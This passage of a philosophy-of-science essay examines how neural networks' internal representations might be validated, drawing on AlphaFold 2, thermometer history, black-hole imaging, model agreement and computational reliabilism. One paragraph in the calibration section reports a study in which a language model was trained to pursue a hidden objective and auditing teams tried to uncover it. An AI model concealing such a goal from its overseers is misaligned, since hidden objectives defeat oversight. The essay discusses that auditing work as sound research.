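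In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) distinguishes two senses of "representation" that researchers tend to conflate. In the functional sense, a pattern of activity is a representation if it has an identifiable effect on what the system does. In the relational sense, it must stand for something in the target. A network's inputs and outputs are representations in the relational sense because people treat them as records of the target. Duede concludes that the network as a whole represents its target.

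It is harder to say what the hidden layers represent. Duede describes a scale from fine-grained models to highly idealised ones. In a linear regression, nearly every term stands for some observed feature of the target. A lattice gas imitates a fluid with points on a two-dimensional grid. It reproduces large-scale flow, but the grid would mislead anyone who used it to infer what a real fluid is made of. Duede classes networks as highly idealised because nobody has given a good general reason to think that their hidden units stand for separate aspects of the target.

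Duede's main example of overinterpreting a network comes from materials science. Researchers had trained a network to predict the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. Activity in the first layer seemed to group the elements much as the periodic table does, while later layers seemed to concern interactions between elements. The researchers concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry, with each layer building more complex features out of simpler ones. Duede objects that they assumed what they needed to show. Each layer is a function of the one before it, but that alone doesn't make its features concepts built from simpler concepts.

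Duede also argues from the premise that every weight may contribute to everything the network represents. If so, retraining would change what each unit contributes, and the meaning of a single unit would be more or less arbitrary. This is another reason not to interpret single units, but it is a weaker objection to interpreting the subspaces and algorithms that stayed fairly stable across training runs.

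Duede's general verdict doesn't fully fit AlphaFold 2 either. The designers arranged the pair numbers in a grid, where the entry in row i and column j belongs to residues i and j. *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2* describes the grid as a generalised contact map, a table of which residues touch each other. AlphaFold 2 also uses these numbers to predict the distances between residues. So we know which pair each block of 128 numbers describes and one kind of information it carries, but not what any single number means. This places AlphaFold 2 somewhere between the regression and the lattice gas.

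### A key for reading the network

Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, accepts that networks look nothing like their targets but argues that this doesn't stop networks from representing them. Sullivan compares networks to toy models such as Schelling's chessboard, which leaves out much, including the cost of moving and institutional racism. Sullivan adopts James Nguyen's view that such a model represents a city if a suitable key turns facts about the model into true claims about the city. Segregation is inevitable on Schelling's board, and the key turns this into the weaker claim that a city whose residents have a mild preference about their neighbours is susceptible to segregation. In the same way, a photograph with inverted colours supports the same conclusions about a person as an ordinary one, provided the viewer knows to invert the colours back.

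For a network, the key would have two steps. An interpretability method first identifies the features the network relies on, and an interpretation then connects them to the target. In AlphaFold 2, the first step might be to find activity from which a probe can decode the distance between two residues. The second might be to infer that those residues are likely to lie close together in the real folded protein.

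Sullivan concedes that scientists may not know the right key. Scientists also need some limit on what counts as a key. Sutter and colleagues matched networks with random weights to an algorithm with a sufficiently powerful map, and an equally powerful key could presumably make an untrained network "represent" protein folding. Schelling's key avoids this problem because it is short and Schelling's own rules suggest it. Kieval makes the related complaint that people who build and use networks don't normally divide them into parts and interpret the parts, as people working with toy models do.

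Those who still think that representation requires similarity can fall back, as Sullivan suggests, on asking whether a network's idealisations are harmless instead of whether it represents its target. But one of Sullivan's main examples is doubtful. Sullivan says that a fully connected network, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer, idealises by treating its inputs as causally independent. But a network can make no assumption about how its inputs are related without assuming that they are unrelated. Sullivan also doesn't say when an idealisation fails, so this position doesn't yet provide a test.

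### What generic networks lack

Kieval's argument concerns networks that scientists take off the shelf and apply with little regard for what they know about the target. On substantive accounts, these networks fail to represent because nobody has mapped their parts onto features of the target. On the account of Khalifa and colleagues, they fail because characterization, one of the five entitlements, is missing. This leaves only what Kieval calls the bare form of surrogative inference, in which the network calculates a result and people conclude that it is true of the target.

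A thoroughgoing deflationist could accept the bare form as enough for representation. Kieval replies that this comes close to making representation trivial. If any reliable inference from one thing to another counts, then a knee that aches before rain might represent the weather. Kieval is no more satisfied with the alternative, which is to say that some of the most successful tools in science represent nothing.

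Kieval doesn't think probes and activation patching solve the problem, because they explain the network and don't necessarily give people a representation they can use to reason about the target. This fairly describes most such work, but none of the five entitlements requires scientists to interpret a model before building it. If researchers used probes and interventions to establish that certain numbers in AlphaFold 2 encode distances, and that the network uses them as distances, they would have characterized that part of the model after training. Whether a network represents its target could then change as people study it, and testing such an interpretation would be one way to validate some of its internal representations.

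### What the triangle inequality adds

Kieval proposes that scientists can characterize a network indirectly, through its architecture. If the designers build in constraints that fit what they know about the target, they have some reason to believe that training will produce internal states that track real structure, even if nobody can say what each state means. Kieval calls this reason "defeasible", meaning later evidence can overturn it.

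The example is AlphaFold 2, whose designers drew on the "evolutionary, physical and geometric constraints of protein structures", as they put it in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. One of these is the triangle inequality. For any three residues i, j and k, the distances d must satisfy

d(i, k) ≤ d(i, j) + d(j, k)

If residues i and j are 5 ångströms apart and j and k are 6 apart, then i and k cannot be more than 11 apart. AlphaFold 2 updates its numbers for i and k by combining those for i and j with those for j and k, across all choices of j. This makes the rule easy to learn but doesn't enforce it, so Kieval overstates the constraint when he describes the network as requiring its estimated distances to obey the rule.

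The inequality also constrains the answer only weakly. Any set of points in space obeys it, so AlphaFold 2's final coordinates would satisfy it even if every atom were in the wrong place. Like conservation of mass in a simulated storm, it rules out some impossible results but doesn't help identify the correct one among those that remain.

A fitting architecture can still raise the probability that a network's internals track the target. The effect of a later test is then

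odds after the test = odds before the test × (chance of passing if the internals track the target ÷ chance of passing if they don't)

Suppose a researcher thinks a generic network has a 20% chance of tracking the real structure and a network with a well-chosen architecture has a 50% chance. Both then pass a test that 90% of networks that track the structure would pass, but only 30% of those that don't. Passing triples the odds for each, from 1:4 to 3:4 for the generic network and from 1:1 to 3:1 for the other, so the probabilities rise to about 43% and 75%.

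The architecture affects only how likely a network is to learn good representations. A copy of AlphaFold 2 with random weights has the same architecture as the trained one, so the architecture alone can't be evidence that training succeeded. When Liu and colleagues restricted a network to two past positions, the restriction suited Newton's law, but they needed a probe to find out that the force had become easy to read. Kieval's argument therefore gives a reason to expect good representations, but it doesn't validate the ones a network has. It also leaves their content unknown, which matters if the purpose is to explain how a protein folds.

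Comparing architectures can provide somewhat more evidence. If a network with a constraint predicts new proteins better than one trained on the same data without it, the constraint probably suits proteins. But this is evidence about behaviour, and a constraint could also help by making training easier.

### How much theory goes into a network?

Knowledge of the target enters through more than the model's architecture. *The Immortal Science of ML* (Andrews, 2025) argues against the "theory-free ideal", the belief that machine learning can or should find patterns in data without any prior ideas about the subject. Andrews uses "theory" to include any knowledge or concepts that scientists bring to the target.

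Part of the argument goes back to David Hume, who observed that no number of past sunrises guarantees another. The "no free lunch" theorems, which Andrews cites, give this problem a mathematical form. Suppose a learner has seen the staircase lamp with every combination of its two switches except both up. Two rules fit what it has seen, one with the lamp on in the missing case and one with it off. Any prediction for that case is right under one rule and wrong under the other. Averaged over all possible rules, no learner does better than a coin toss on cases it hasn't seen. A learner can do better only if its biases suit the rules that actually occur, such as the way electricians wire staircases.

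Andrews then shows how much theory went into AlphaFold 2. Its inputs include aligned sequences of related proteins because biologists know that residues which tend to change together in evolution may touch in the folded protein. Its loss function gives substantial weight to the orientation of the residues and, late in training, penalises impossible bond geometry. Researchers could recognise its success only because experimenters had determined other structures to compare its predictions with.

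A contrasting case is a popular method for studying which genes are active in individual cells. Researchers reduce measurements of thousands of genes to a few dozen dimensions, then use a second method to reduce those to a two-dimensional coloured plot. Advocates recommend this because it needs few prior hypotheses. Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested it in 2021 on a simple shape with a known structure. The shape was unrecognisable in the resulting plot, and the points fell into groups that didn't exist in the original.

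Two hand-picked cases can't show that theory made the difference, especially since AlphaFold 2 was trained on known structures, while the gene plots were made without known right answers. Andrews also denies that reliance on theory comes in degrees, which is hard to accept. Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* describes 32 weather networks from 2021 whose builders used almost no scientific knowledge of the weather. The networks' forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading physics-based model. The builders chose variables and a grid, so they did rely on theory in Andrews's sense, but far less than AlphaFold's designers did.

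AlphaFold 2 is a counterexample to premise 2 of the sceptical argument, the claim that learned representations have no support from theory. Among the choices Andrews lists, data and labels fix what the inputs and outputs mean, a loss function rewards some outputs over others, and an architecture makes some internal states easier to learn. But these choices don't usually single out one internal representation as correct, and for a generic network the built-in assumptions may be no more specific than that similar inputs have similar outputs. A defensible version of the premise is that theory narrows what a network may learn, often only slightly, without specifying what its internal states should represent.

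### Prediction and understanding

Some scientists care less about whether a network represents its target than about whether it helps them understand the target. In early 2020, a staff member of the protein-folding game Foldit wrote that AlphaFold had improved the prediction of structures but "hasn't directly increased our understanding" of how sequence relates to structure. Boge opens a paper on the gap between scientific success and human understanding with this remark.

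Beisbart examines this complaint without relying on any one theory of explanation. To understand why something happened, a person needs an explanation that is correct or at least fits the main facts. They must also accept it, have good reason to accept it, and be able to reason with it, for example about what would have happened under other conditions. Beisbart then imagines a scientist who has trained a generic network and used it to predict a thunderstorm, but knows little else about it. The forecast amounts to an argument:

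1. The atmosphere is now in state x.
2. Its later state depends on its present state in the way that the network's function f describes.
3. So its later state will be f(x).

Depending on the theory of explanation, a valid argument explains something only if it contains a law, a cause or a mechanism, or fits a pattern that unifies many phenomena. Step 2 may meet this requirement, but the scientist can't tell. In a simulation, the corresponding step includes the equations of fluid flow, which also explain how water moves through a pipe. The scientist using the network has no definite explanation to accept, justify or reason with. They can run the network on other inputs and learn to anticipate its forecasts, but Beisbart regards this as at most a lesser kind of understanding.

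A 2023 study by Lemos and colleagues is only an apparent exception. They trained a network on the observed orbits of the solar system and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it, but they had built the network as a graph whose connections stood for forces between bodies, and had assumed Newton's second and third laws. Beisbart sums this up as "explanation in, explanation out". The phrase also describes a limit of Kieval's proposal, since scientists who can infer more from a network's architecture about what it has learned must have known more before they trained it.

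Networks can still contribute to understanding in other ways. Beisbart discusses a study in which Knüsel and Baumberger used a different kind of learned model to reproduce the rise in global temperature. The model succeeded only when its inputs included the human influence on the climate. If the model responds to these inputs as the climate would, this result supports the conclusion that human activity caused at least part of the warming. Researchers can draw that conclusion without knowing how the model works inside, but they need a reason to trust how it responds when its inputs change.

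Beisbart also considers a way to do without prior explanations. If a network predicted correctly across an extremely broad range of cases, it would plausibly be tracking real laws or causes, even if nobody could say which. Beisbart has no objection in principle but thinks that current networks are too narrow, so correlations could account for their success. AlphaFold 2 covers a huge range of proteins, but it predicts only their structure, and most new proteins resemble ones in its training data.

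## What can test a representation when no theory says what it should be?

Scientists relied on thermometers long before they had a sound theory of heat. They couldn't see temperature, so they had to infer it from something visible, such as the height h of a column of mercury, using a rule T = f(h). To test the rule they needed the true temperatures, but a thermometer was their only way to find them. The philosopher Hasok Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, according to NYU's lecture notes *Inventing Temperature*, which follow his book of that name. Researchers who use probes to interpret a network's internal activity have the same problem, since they need the right values to train the probes.

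### Thermometers and microscopes

Thermometers filled with different liquids could agree at the freezing and boiling points of water and disagree in between. When mercury showed 50 degrees, alcohol showed 44 and water 26. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find the best liquid by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the temperature of the mixture. When the calculated temperature was 40 degrees, mercury showed 38.6 and alcohol 33.7, so De Luc preferred mercury. But the calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree. John Dalton, who held a different theory of heat, rejected that assumption.

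Henri Victor Regnault avoided the dispute by comparing thermometers of the same type with one another. If two mercury thermometers in the same bath disagree, at least one must be wrong. Regnault's results, published in 1847, counted against mercury at high temperatures. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. Two air thermometers filled with air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 degrees.

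This test needed very little theory. Its main assumption was that a body has only one temperature at a time, which Chang calls the principle of single value. But thermometers of one type can agree with each other and still be wrong. If several types had each agreed internally while disagreeing with one another, the test could not have shown which type was right. Confirmation from theory came later, when experiments by James Joule and William Thomson showed that Regnault's air thermometers agreed in practice with the temperature scale of thermodynamics, as *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* reports.

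Microscopes have a similar history. According to Hacking's *Microscopes*, biologists had been using them for two centuries before anyone properly understood how they worked, which took Ernst Abbe's explanation of the role of diffraction in 1873. Hacking argues that people need theory to make a microscope but not to use one. They learn to tell real structures from artifacts by practice, for example by watching a fine glass needle inject fluid into the part of a cell they are looking at. Practice did not always settle the matter quickly. In the 1860s, microscopists were still debating whether certain globules, which turned out to be artifacts, belonged to living tissue or to the instrument.

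Hacking's best-known argument concerns small dots that an electron microscope shows in blood platelets. A fluorescence microscope, which uses light instead of electrons, shows dots in the same places. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if two unrelated physical processes produced the same false pattern. The argument doesn't require a theory of what the dots are, but it does require knowing enough about the two instruments to be confident that they wouldn't fail in the same way.

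### Are networks instruments?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Ramón Alvarado argues that simulations are instruments, like thermometers and microscopes, rather than models or experiments. A model can exist on paper, but a simulation has to run before it represents anything, much as a thermometer has to respond to its surroundings. If networks were instruments too, scientists might establish their reliability as Regnault did, without knowing what happens inside them.

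Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that this does not work for networks. The paper distinguishes two kinds of instrument. Some rely on a physical process. In a Geiger counter, a radioactive particle frees an electron, which frees others until there is a measurable charge. Because the particle causes the reading, users can trust the counter within tested limits even if they don't know the physics. Galileo likewise improved telescopes without an adequate theory of lenses. Other instruments, such as simulations, carry out a procedure, and users can trust them because they know which principles the procedure follows and when those principles apply.

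A network fits neither description. Its output depends on a learned function, not on a direct physical link to the target. Because networks lack what Creel calls functional transparency, nobody knows which principles that function implements. Duede doesn't think a good record on test data is enough, because of the underspecification D'Amour and colleagues found and because events that are rare in the test data may be common elsewhere. Comparing networks to human experts doesn't help either, because an expert's reliability depends on having good reasons.

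The contrast between networks and physical instruments is less sharp than Duede suggests. Heat caused the readings of all Regnault's mercury thermometers, yet they disagreed by several degrees. A network that receives data from a sensor is also causally connected to what the sensor measures. A bigger difference is how much of an instrument's range its users can test. A thermometer responds to one quantity along a smooth curve, so a few dozen comparisons cover most of the temperatures it will measure. A network with 1,000 inputs, each either high or low, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible input combinations, and no set of tests could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. Duede accepts that networks can be reliable and concludes that scientists need a new kind of reason to believe that they are.

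### Calibrating on known answers

Researchers can test a method on cases whose answers they know before using it on an unknown case. Astronomers did this on a large scale to produce the first image of a black hole, M87*, at the centre of the galaxy M87. They used the Event Horizon Telescope, a group of radio telescopes around the world. Each pair of telescopes supplies a little information about the image at one scale and orientation. With so few pairs, many very different images fit the data, so the astronomers had to use computer programs that select an image based on assumptions, such as that it is smooth.

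*First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (2019) describes how the astronomers tested those assumptions. They drew four simple shapes: a ring, a crescent, a disk and a pair of blobs. They calculated what the telescopes would have recorded from each shape, added realistic errors, and had three imaging programs reconstruct the shapes from these simulated data under many settings. They kept a setting only if it reproduced the known shapes well and fitted the real data.

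| Program | Settings tried | Settings kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIFMAP | 1,008 | 30 | 3.0% |
| eht-imaging | 37,500 | 1,572 | 4.2% |
| SMILI | 10,800 | 529 | 4.9% |

Programs tuned on rings might find rings even where there are none. To test this, the astronomers removed the disk from the set, chose the settings again using only the other three shapes, and gave the programs the data from the disk. All three programs produced a disk. With the real data from M87*, they produced a ring about 40 microarcseconds across. Doboszewski and Elder (2024), in *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope*, add that the algorithms also reconstructed a picture of Frosty the Snowman in an earlier trial. These tests support the claim that the programs would have shown something else if M87* had looked different.

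Interpretability researchers can calibrate their tools in a similar way. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, without that access, did not. The result shows that investigators can sometimes find a planted goal, but it is weaker evidence for tools that read internal activity, because the training data also contained strong clues.

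Calibration works only if the known cases are enough like the unknown one. A planted goal may be easier to find than one that a network develops on its own, and an artificial dataset may lack the awkward features of real data. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder 2026) gives an example from cosmology. Researchers trained a network on galaxies from one family of simulated universes. It could estimate the density of matter in a universe to within about 10% from a single galaxy. It failed on galaxies from a different family of simulations, and a network trained on the second family failed on the first. Each network would have passed any calibration that used only its own family, but real galaxies come from neither family.

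### Agreement between separately trained models

Regnault's comparison also suggests training several networks and checking whether they learn the same representation. A feature that appears in only one network may be an accident of that network's random starting weights, but the same accident is unlikely to recur in all of them.

How much this adds depends on whether the networks could share a mistake. Take the figures from the earlier test of a generic network, so that a feature has a 20% chance of being real, and a network shows it 90% of the time if it is real and 30% if it is not. As before, each network that shows the feature triples the odds, which start at 1 to 4. With five independent networks, they become

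(1/4) × 3⁵ = 243/4

or about 98%. If one flaw in the data determined what all five showed, they would count as a single piece of evidence, and the probability would be only about 43%, as it was after one test.

Scientists rarely know which of these situations they are in. The middle column below assumes a 10% chance that the networks share a single source of error.

| Networks that all show the feature | Independent errors | 10% chance of a shared source | Certainly a shared source |
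|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 69% | 65% | 43% |
| 5 | 98% | 83% | 43% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 77% | 43% |

Even a small chance of a shared source greatly weakens the evidence from agreement. In the middle column, agreement among ten networks is less convincing than agreement among five. Independent networks would sometimes miss a real feature, so perfect agreement among ten suggests that they are not independent.

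Networks agree to some extent. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve, even when some learn from images and others from text. Huh and colleagues compared two networks by listing the items each placed closest to a given item and measuring how far the lists overlapped. More capable language models overlapped more with image models, but the highest overlap between the two kinds was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is fewer than two shared items in lists of ten. Unrelated networks would overlap by about 0.01 on a collection of about 1,000 items, so 0.16 is well above chance but far from a shared representation. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was mostly noise.

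Part of the trend may come from the measurements. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common similarity scores rise as networks get larger, even when the networks are not really more similar. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data, the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items largely disappeared. Networks still tended to have the same items as close neighbours, though not at the same distances. This supports a more modest claim than the original, and it would not justify treating a particular direction in one network as a fact about the world.

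*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 60 models of molecules, materials and proteins. On structures like those in their training data, the models that performed well had similar representations, while weaker models differed from them and from one another, as one would expect if there were more ways to be wrong than right. On very different structures, however, nearly all the models had similar representations that carried little information. Someone who measured only agreement could therefore not have distinguished shared success from shared failure.

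Shared errors are common in language models too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one set of questions. Models picking wrong answers at random on four-option questions would match only a third of the time.

The astronomers who imaged M87* took precautions against shared errors. Before the tests with known shapes, four teams worked on the data for seven weeks without being allowed to discuss it. Two mainly used CLEAN, a standard method that builds an image out of bright points. The others started from possible images and adjusted them to fit the data. All four found a ring that was brighter in the south, but its thickness and brightness differed between their images, so the collaboration trusted only the features the images had in common.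 As Doboszewski and Elder acknowledge, the teams still relied on the same telescopes and had much of the same training.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has questioned whether agreement between models means anything. If several models make incompatible assumptions, at most one can be right, so agreement with the others adds nothing. Doboszewski and Elder answer that the imaging algorithms don't represent the black hole. They are more like parts of a telescope, because they can reconstruct a disk as easily as a snowman. This answer is less useful for a network, whose internal representation is what we are trying to validate. Doboszewski and Elder also make a point that applies better to networks, which is that models with different false assumptions can still support a conclusion that doesn't depend on any of them. But the assumptions have to differ in the ways that matter. Several dark matter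 simulations they discuss agreed because they shared a numerical artifact.

Comparing five networks that share an architecture and training data, and differ only in their random starting weights, is a weak test. A stronger test would use data from different instruments and architectures with different biases, just as Hacking's two microscopes rely on different physical processes.

### Predicting something new

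A representation is more convincing if it leads to a correct prediction about the world that nobody used in finding it. If the representation were an artifact, there would be little reason for the prediction to come true. Hu and colleagues ask for this kind of outside test.

Protein models provide a simple case. Simon and Zou (2025), in *InterPLM*, applied sparse autoencoders to ESM-2, a network trained to fill in missing residues in protein sequences. In a single layer, they found up to 2,548 features that matched known biological concepts, such as binding sites, compared with at most 46 individual neurons. One feature responded to the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes, but also to a protein for which the reference database listed no Nudix box. This implied a prediction that the database was incomplete, and a second database did list the pattern. The success is real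 but modest, because the check was not fully independent. Such patterns are identified in both databases largely from sequences, which the network also learned from. A chemist could test the prediction more rigorously by measuring what the protein does.

In medicine, researchers can test what a model has learned on new patients. In January 2026 the companies Goodfire and Prima Mente reported on a model that detects signs of Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood (*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*). They found that the model relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments. They then built a much simpler classifier from fragment lengths, and it also worked on a separate group of patients. This is evidence that fragment length is a real signal. It doesn't show that the disease causes the difference, since the handling of blood samples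 can also affect fragment length. A separate group would expose that problem only if its samples had been handled differently.

An older study went further in separating the search for hypotheses from the tests. Doctors cannot normally tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, but networks can. Delavari, Özturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Explainability, and the Scientific Method*, studied images that highlighted what such a network responded to and wrote down 14 possible differences between male and female eyes. Nine of the 14 held up on a separate set of photographs, and five of those nine held up on a further set. Male retinas had longer blood vessels with more branches, for example.

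The second round of tests mattered because a long list of guesses will usually include some lucky ones. If all 14 hypotheses had been false and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, then on average 0.7 would have passed the first round and about 0.035 would have passed both. Five confirmed differences are far more than chance would explain.

But the tests confirmed only facts about eyes. The network may not have used vessel length at all, and the researchers could have noticed a real difference while misreading what the highlighted images showed about the network. To validate the representation as well, they would need a probe and an intervention for vessel length. A failed prediction would also be ambiguous, because the researchers could have misinterpreted an accurate representation.

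### Teaching a network's concept to experts

If an internal feature corresponds to a real pattern, people may be able to learn that pattern and apply it to new cases. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with chess, using Google DeepMind's AlphaZero. The program learned only by playing against itself, without human games, so it could have learned ideas that human players lack.

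They looked for concepts by comparing the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected. Let z⁺ be the network's internal activity in positions from a chosen line, and z⁻ its activity in positions from a rejected one. A concept is a direction v for which

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

across many pairs. The dot product measures how far the activity lies along the direction, so the concept is more strongly present in the play that AlphaZero preferred. To exclude directions that nobody could use, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept. They kept the concept only if the weaker version then chose better moves in other positions that involved it. They also removed concepts that they could reconstruct well from the network's activity on human games, since those were probably not new.

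In the final test, four leading grandmasters first solved a set of positions on their own, then studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and finally solved new ones. The table shows how often they chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | +42 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | +25 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | +17 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | +6 |

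All four grandmasters improved, which is encouraging because players at this level have little left to learn from ordinary puzzles. But each stage had only 12 to 16 positions, and the fourth's improvement was a single position. No comparison group studied positions unrelated to the concepts, so some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from knowing that AlphaZero's moves tend to be unusual.

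Learning a concept does not show that it corresponds to anything. People can learn astrology well enough to agree on what a chart means. In chess, the rules provide an outside standard, because a strong move improves the chance of winning regardless of what anyone believes about it. The retina study also had an outside standard, since the researchers knew each patient's sex. They taught the new features to 26 ophthalmologists, who had done no better than chance before the training and improved significantly afterward. For a network that models an unexplored part of nature, experts might learn to predict the network's output without getting better at predicting nature.

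The test can also fail for reasons unrelated to the network. A representation may be accurate but involve too many variables for a person to hold in mind, so a concept that nobody can learn may still be right.

### Discovery first, justification later

In several of these cases, people took an idea from a network and tested it by other means. Duede argues that a network's opacity does no harm when it is used this way, but becomes a serious problem when the network's output is itself the claim and only the process that produced it could justify it. Philosophers have long made a similar distinction between the context of discovery, where an idea may come from anywhere, and the context of justification, where someone has to show that it is correct.

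The clearest example comes from mathematics. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing Mathematics by Guiding Human Intuition with AI*, suspected a link between geometric and algebraic descriptions of a knot. They trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity, the signature, from geometric measurements. It was 78% accurate, far better than guessing, so a link probably existed. They then calculated that three of the measurements affected the prediction more than the rest. Mathematicians used these three to form a conjecture, corrected it after finding counterexamples, and proved the corrected version. The proof doesn't refer to the network, so it would be valid even if the network's internal representation were meaningless.

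In empirical science, the later test is rarely as conclusive. DeVries, Viégas and colleagues trained a network to predict where aftershocks would occur (*Deep Learning of Aftershock Patterns Following Large Earthquakes*, 2018). They scored predictions by the chance that a place with an aftershock would get a higher rating than a place without one. The network scored 0.85 and the usual physical measure 0.58. They also found that a few known quantities from the physics of stress accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. This gave geophysicists a reason to study those quantities, which they could do without examining the network's internals. Mignan and Broccardo then showed that a formula with two adjustable numbers did as well as the network, which had more than 13,000 (*One Neuron Versus Deep Learning in Aftershock Prediction*, 2019). The network had led researchers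 to useful information, but its accuracy was not evidence that it had found a complex pattern.

Testing a model's suggestions afterwards also doesn't reveal what the model failed to suggest. Doboszewski and Elder describe a search for asteroids in the archive of the Hubble Space Telescope. Volunteers marked trails in some of the images, and researchers used these to train a network that searched the rest. It flagged 2,487 new trails, and scientists inspected them and confirmed 1,701. They had no similar check on trails that the network missed, and a biased representation could make it miss the same kind of asteroid every time. Opacity can therefore affect discovery as well as justification, because it influences which ideas scientists test.

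Duede's distinction is least reassuring when nobody can carry out the later test. PRIMO, a machine learning method that does not use a neural network, produced an image of M87* about twice as sharp as the original from the same observations. It had learned from 30,720 simulated images of black holes how fine and coarse details go together, and it used this to fill in what the telescopes had not recorded. Astronomers can check the coarse features against the earlier images, but they have no independent observation of the finer ones, so the reasons to believe those have to come from the method and the simulations.

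Those reasons are fairly good for M87*, since PRIMO also recovered test images unlike the ones it had learned from. They would be weaker for Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. When astronomers compared simulations of it with 11 observational constraints, every simulation failed at least one, and the astronomers could not tell whether the physics, the numerical methods or the measurements were at fault. Doboszewski and Elder would trust an opaque method beyond the range of established benchmarks only if independent methods gave the same result. That condition cannot yet be met for details too fine for any other method to detect.

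## When can outputs be trusted if the representations are unvalidated?

Process reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman illustrated it with an espresso machine. Someone who has had good coffee from the machine every day for a year can expect another good cup tomorrow, even with no idea how it works. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) applied this view to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. It holds that researchers are justified in believing a reliable simulation's result, whether or not anyone can follow the calculation. If the same is true of neural networks, scientists could trust a reliable network's outputs without validating its representations.

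### What makes a process reliable

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the view to machine learning and treats reliability as a propensity. A reliable algorithm would give true outputs in most of the cases it might be given, where "true" means roughly adequate for the purpose. A good record is evidence of this propensity, but an unreliable process can also produce a good record by luck.

Goldman did not require people to know that a process is reliable before they rely on it. Durán and Formanek think scientists need more, because an unreliable check is worth little. Nobody should trust a run of Schelling's segregation model, for example, if the program meant to scatter the agents at random doesn't do so. Scientists therefore need a chain of reliable methods, and Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where the chain ends.

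They name four sources of reliability, which appear in the first four rows below. Durán later added the judgement of scientific and other communities.

| Source of reliability | In a simulation | In a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Checks on the code and arithmetic, and comparison with observations | Mostly comparison with observations |
| Robustness analysis | Models with different structures give the same result, and modellers find the common structure that produces it | Networks may agree, but it is hard to find out what structure they have in common |
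| History of implementations | Methods that worked survive, and methods that failed die out | The training method may have a long history, but a newly trained network has none |
| Expert knowledge | Scientists choose the equations and judge the results | Scientists choose the data, labels and settings, and judge the results |
| Community judgement | Debate, replication and further tests | The same |

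These indicators can reveal a problem without anyone tracing a calculation. Durán's example is Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses because of software faults. There were four reasons to distrust it: its makers had tested the software poorly, its error messages were cryptic, its operators had too little training to understand them, and it had no backup safety mechanism.

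It is less clear how the indicators together justify trust. Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation a strong indicator, because it rests on mathematics, and expert knowledge a weak one, because experts can be idiosyncratic. That ranking is not very reassuring for a learned model, because verification covers little of it. Durán also leaves open how to weigh indicators that conflict, so two careful people could agree on every indicator and still disagree about whether to trust a network.

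### A face classifier with a high score

High accuracy is only one indicator that outputs can be trusted. Durán shows why it isn't enough, using a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, some 1,120 of people with no convictions and the rest of people whom courts had convicted or police were seeking. The network had a 0.954 probability of scoring a random photograph from the criminal group higher than a random one from the other group. Durán takes this to mean that it classified about 95% of faces correctly, which is a different quantity. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so their procedure alone did not produce the high score. They announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

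Durán judges the face classifier unreliable despite its score, because whether someone is a criminal depends on laws, courts and social conditions, and the network has no connection to any body of knowledge about these. That verdict is surely right, but it complicates the claim that computational reliabilism relies only on evidence from outside the algorithm. One of its indicators is how well programmers have built scientific concepts and laws into the algorithm. In a simulation, someone can point to the relevant lines of code, but an assessor who doesn't look inside a network can examine only the concepts behind its labels, inputs and architecture, not those in the function it learned. The labels alone were enough to show that the face classifier was unreliable, but checking labels would not reveal that a network with sound ones had learned a bad shortcut.

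This indicator also requires some theory of the target. Where none exists, an assessor has little evidence except test results, which Durán considers insufficient by themselves. Computational reliabilism is therefore least helpful where the sceptical argument is strongest. The theory can be simple, though. Knowing that a conviction depends on much besides the person convicted was enough to reject the face classifier.

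### Transparency or entitlement instead?

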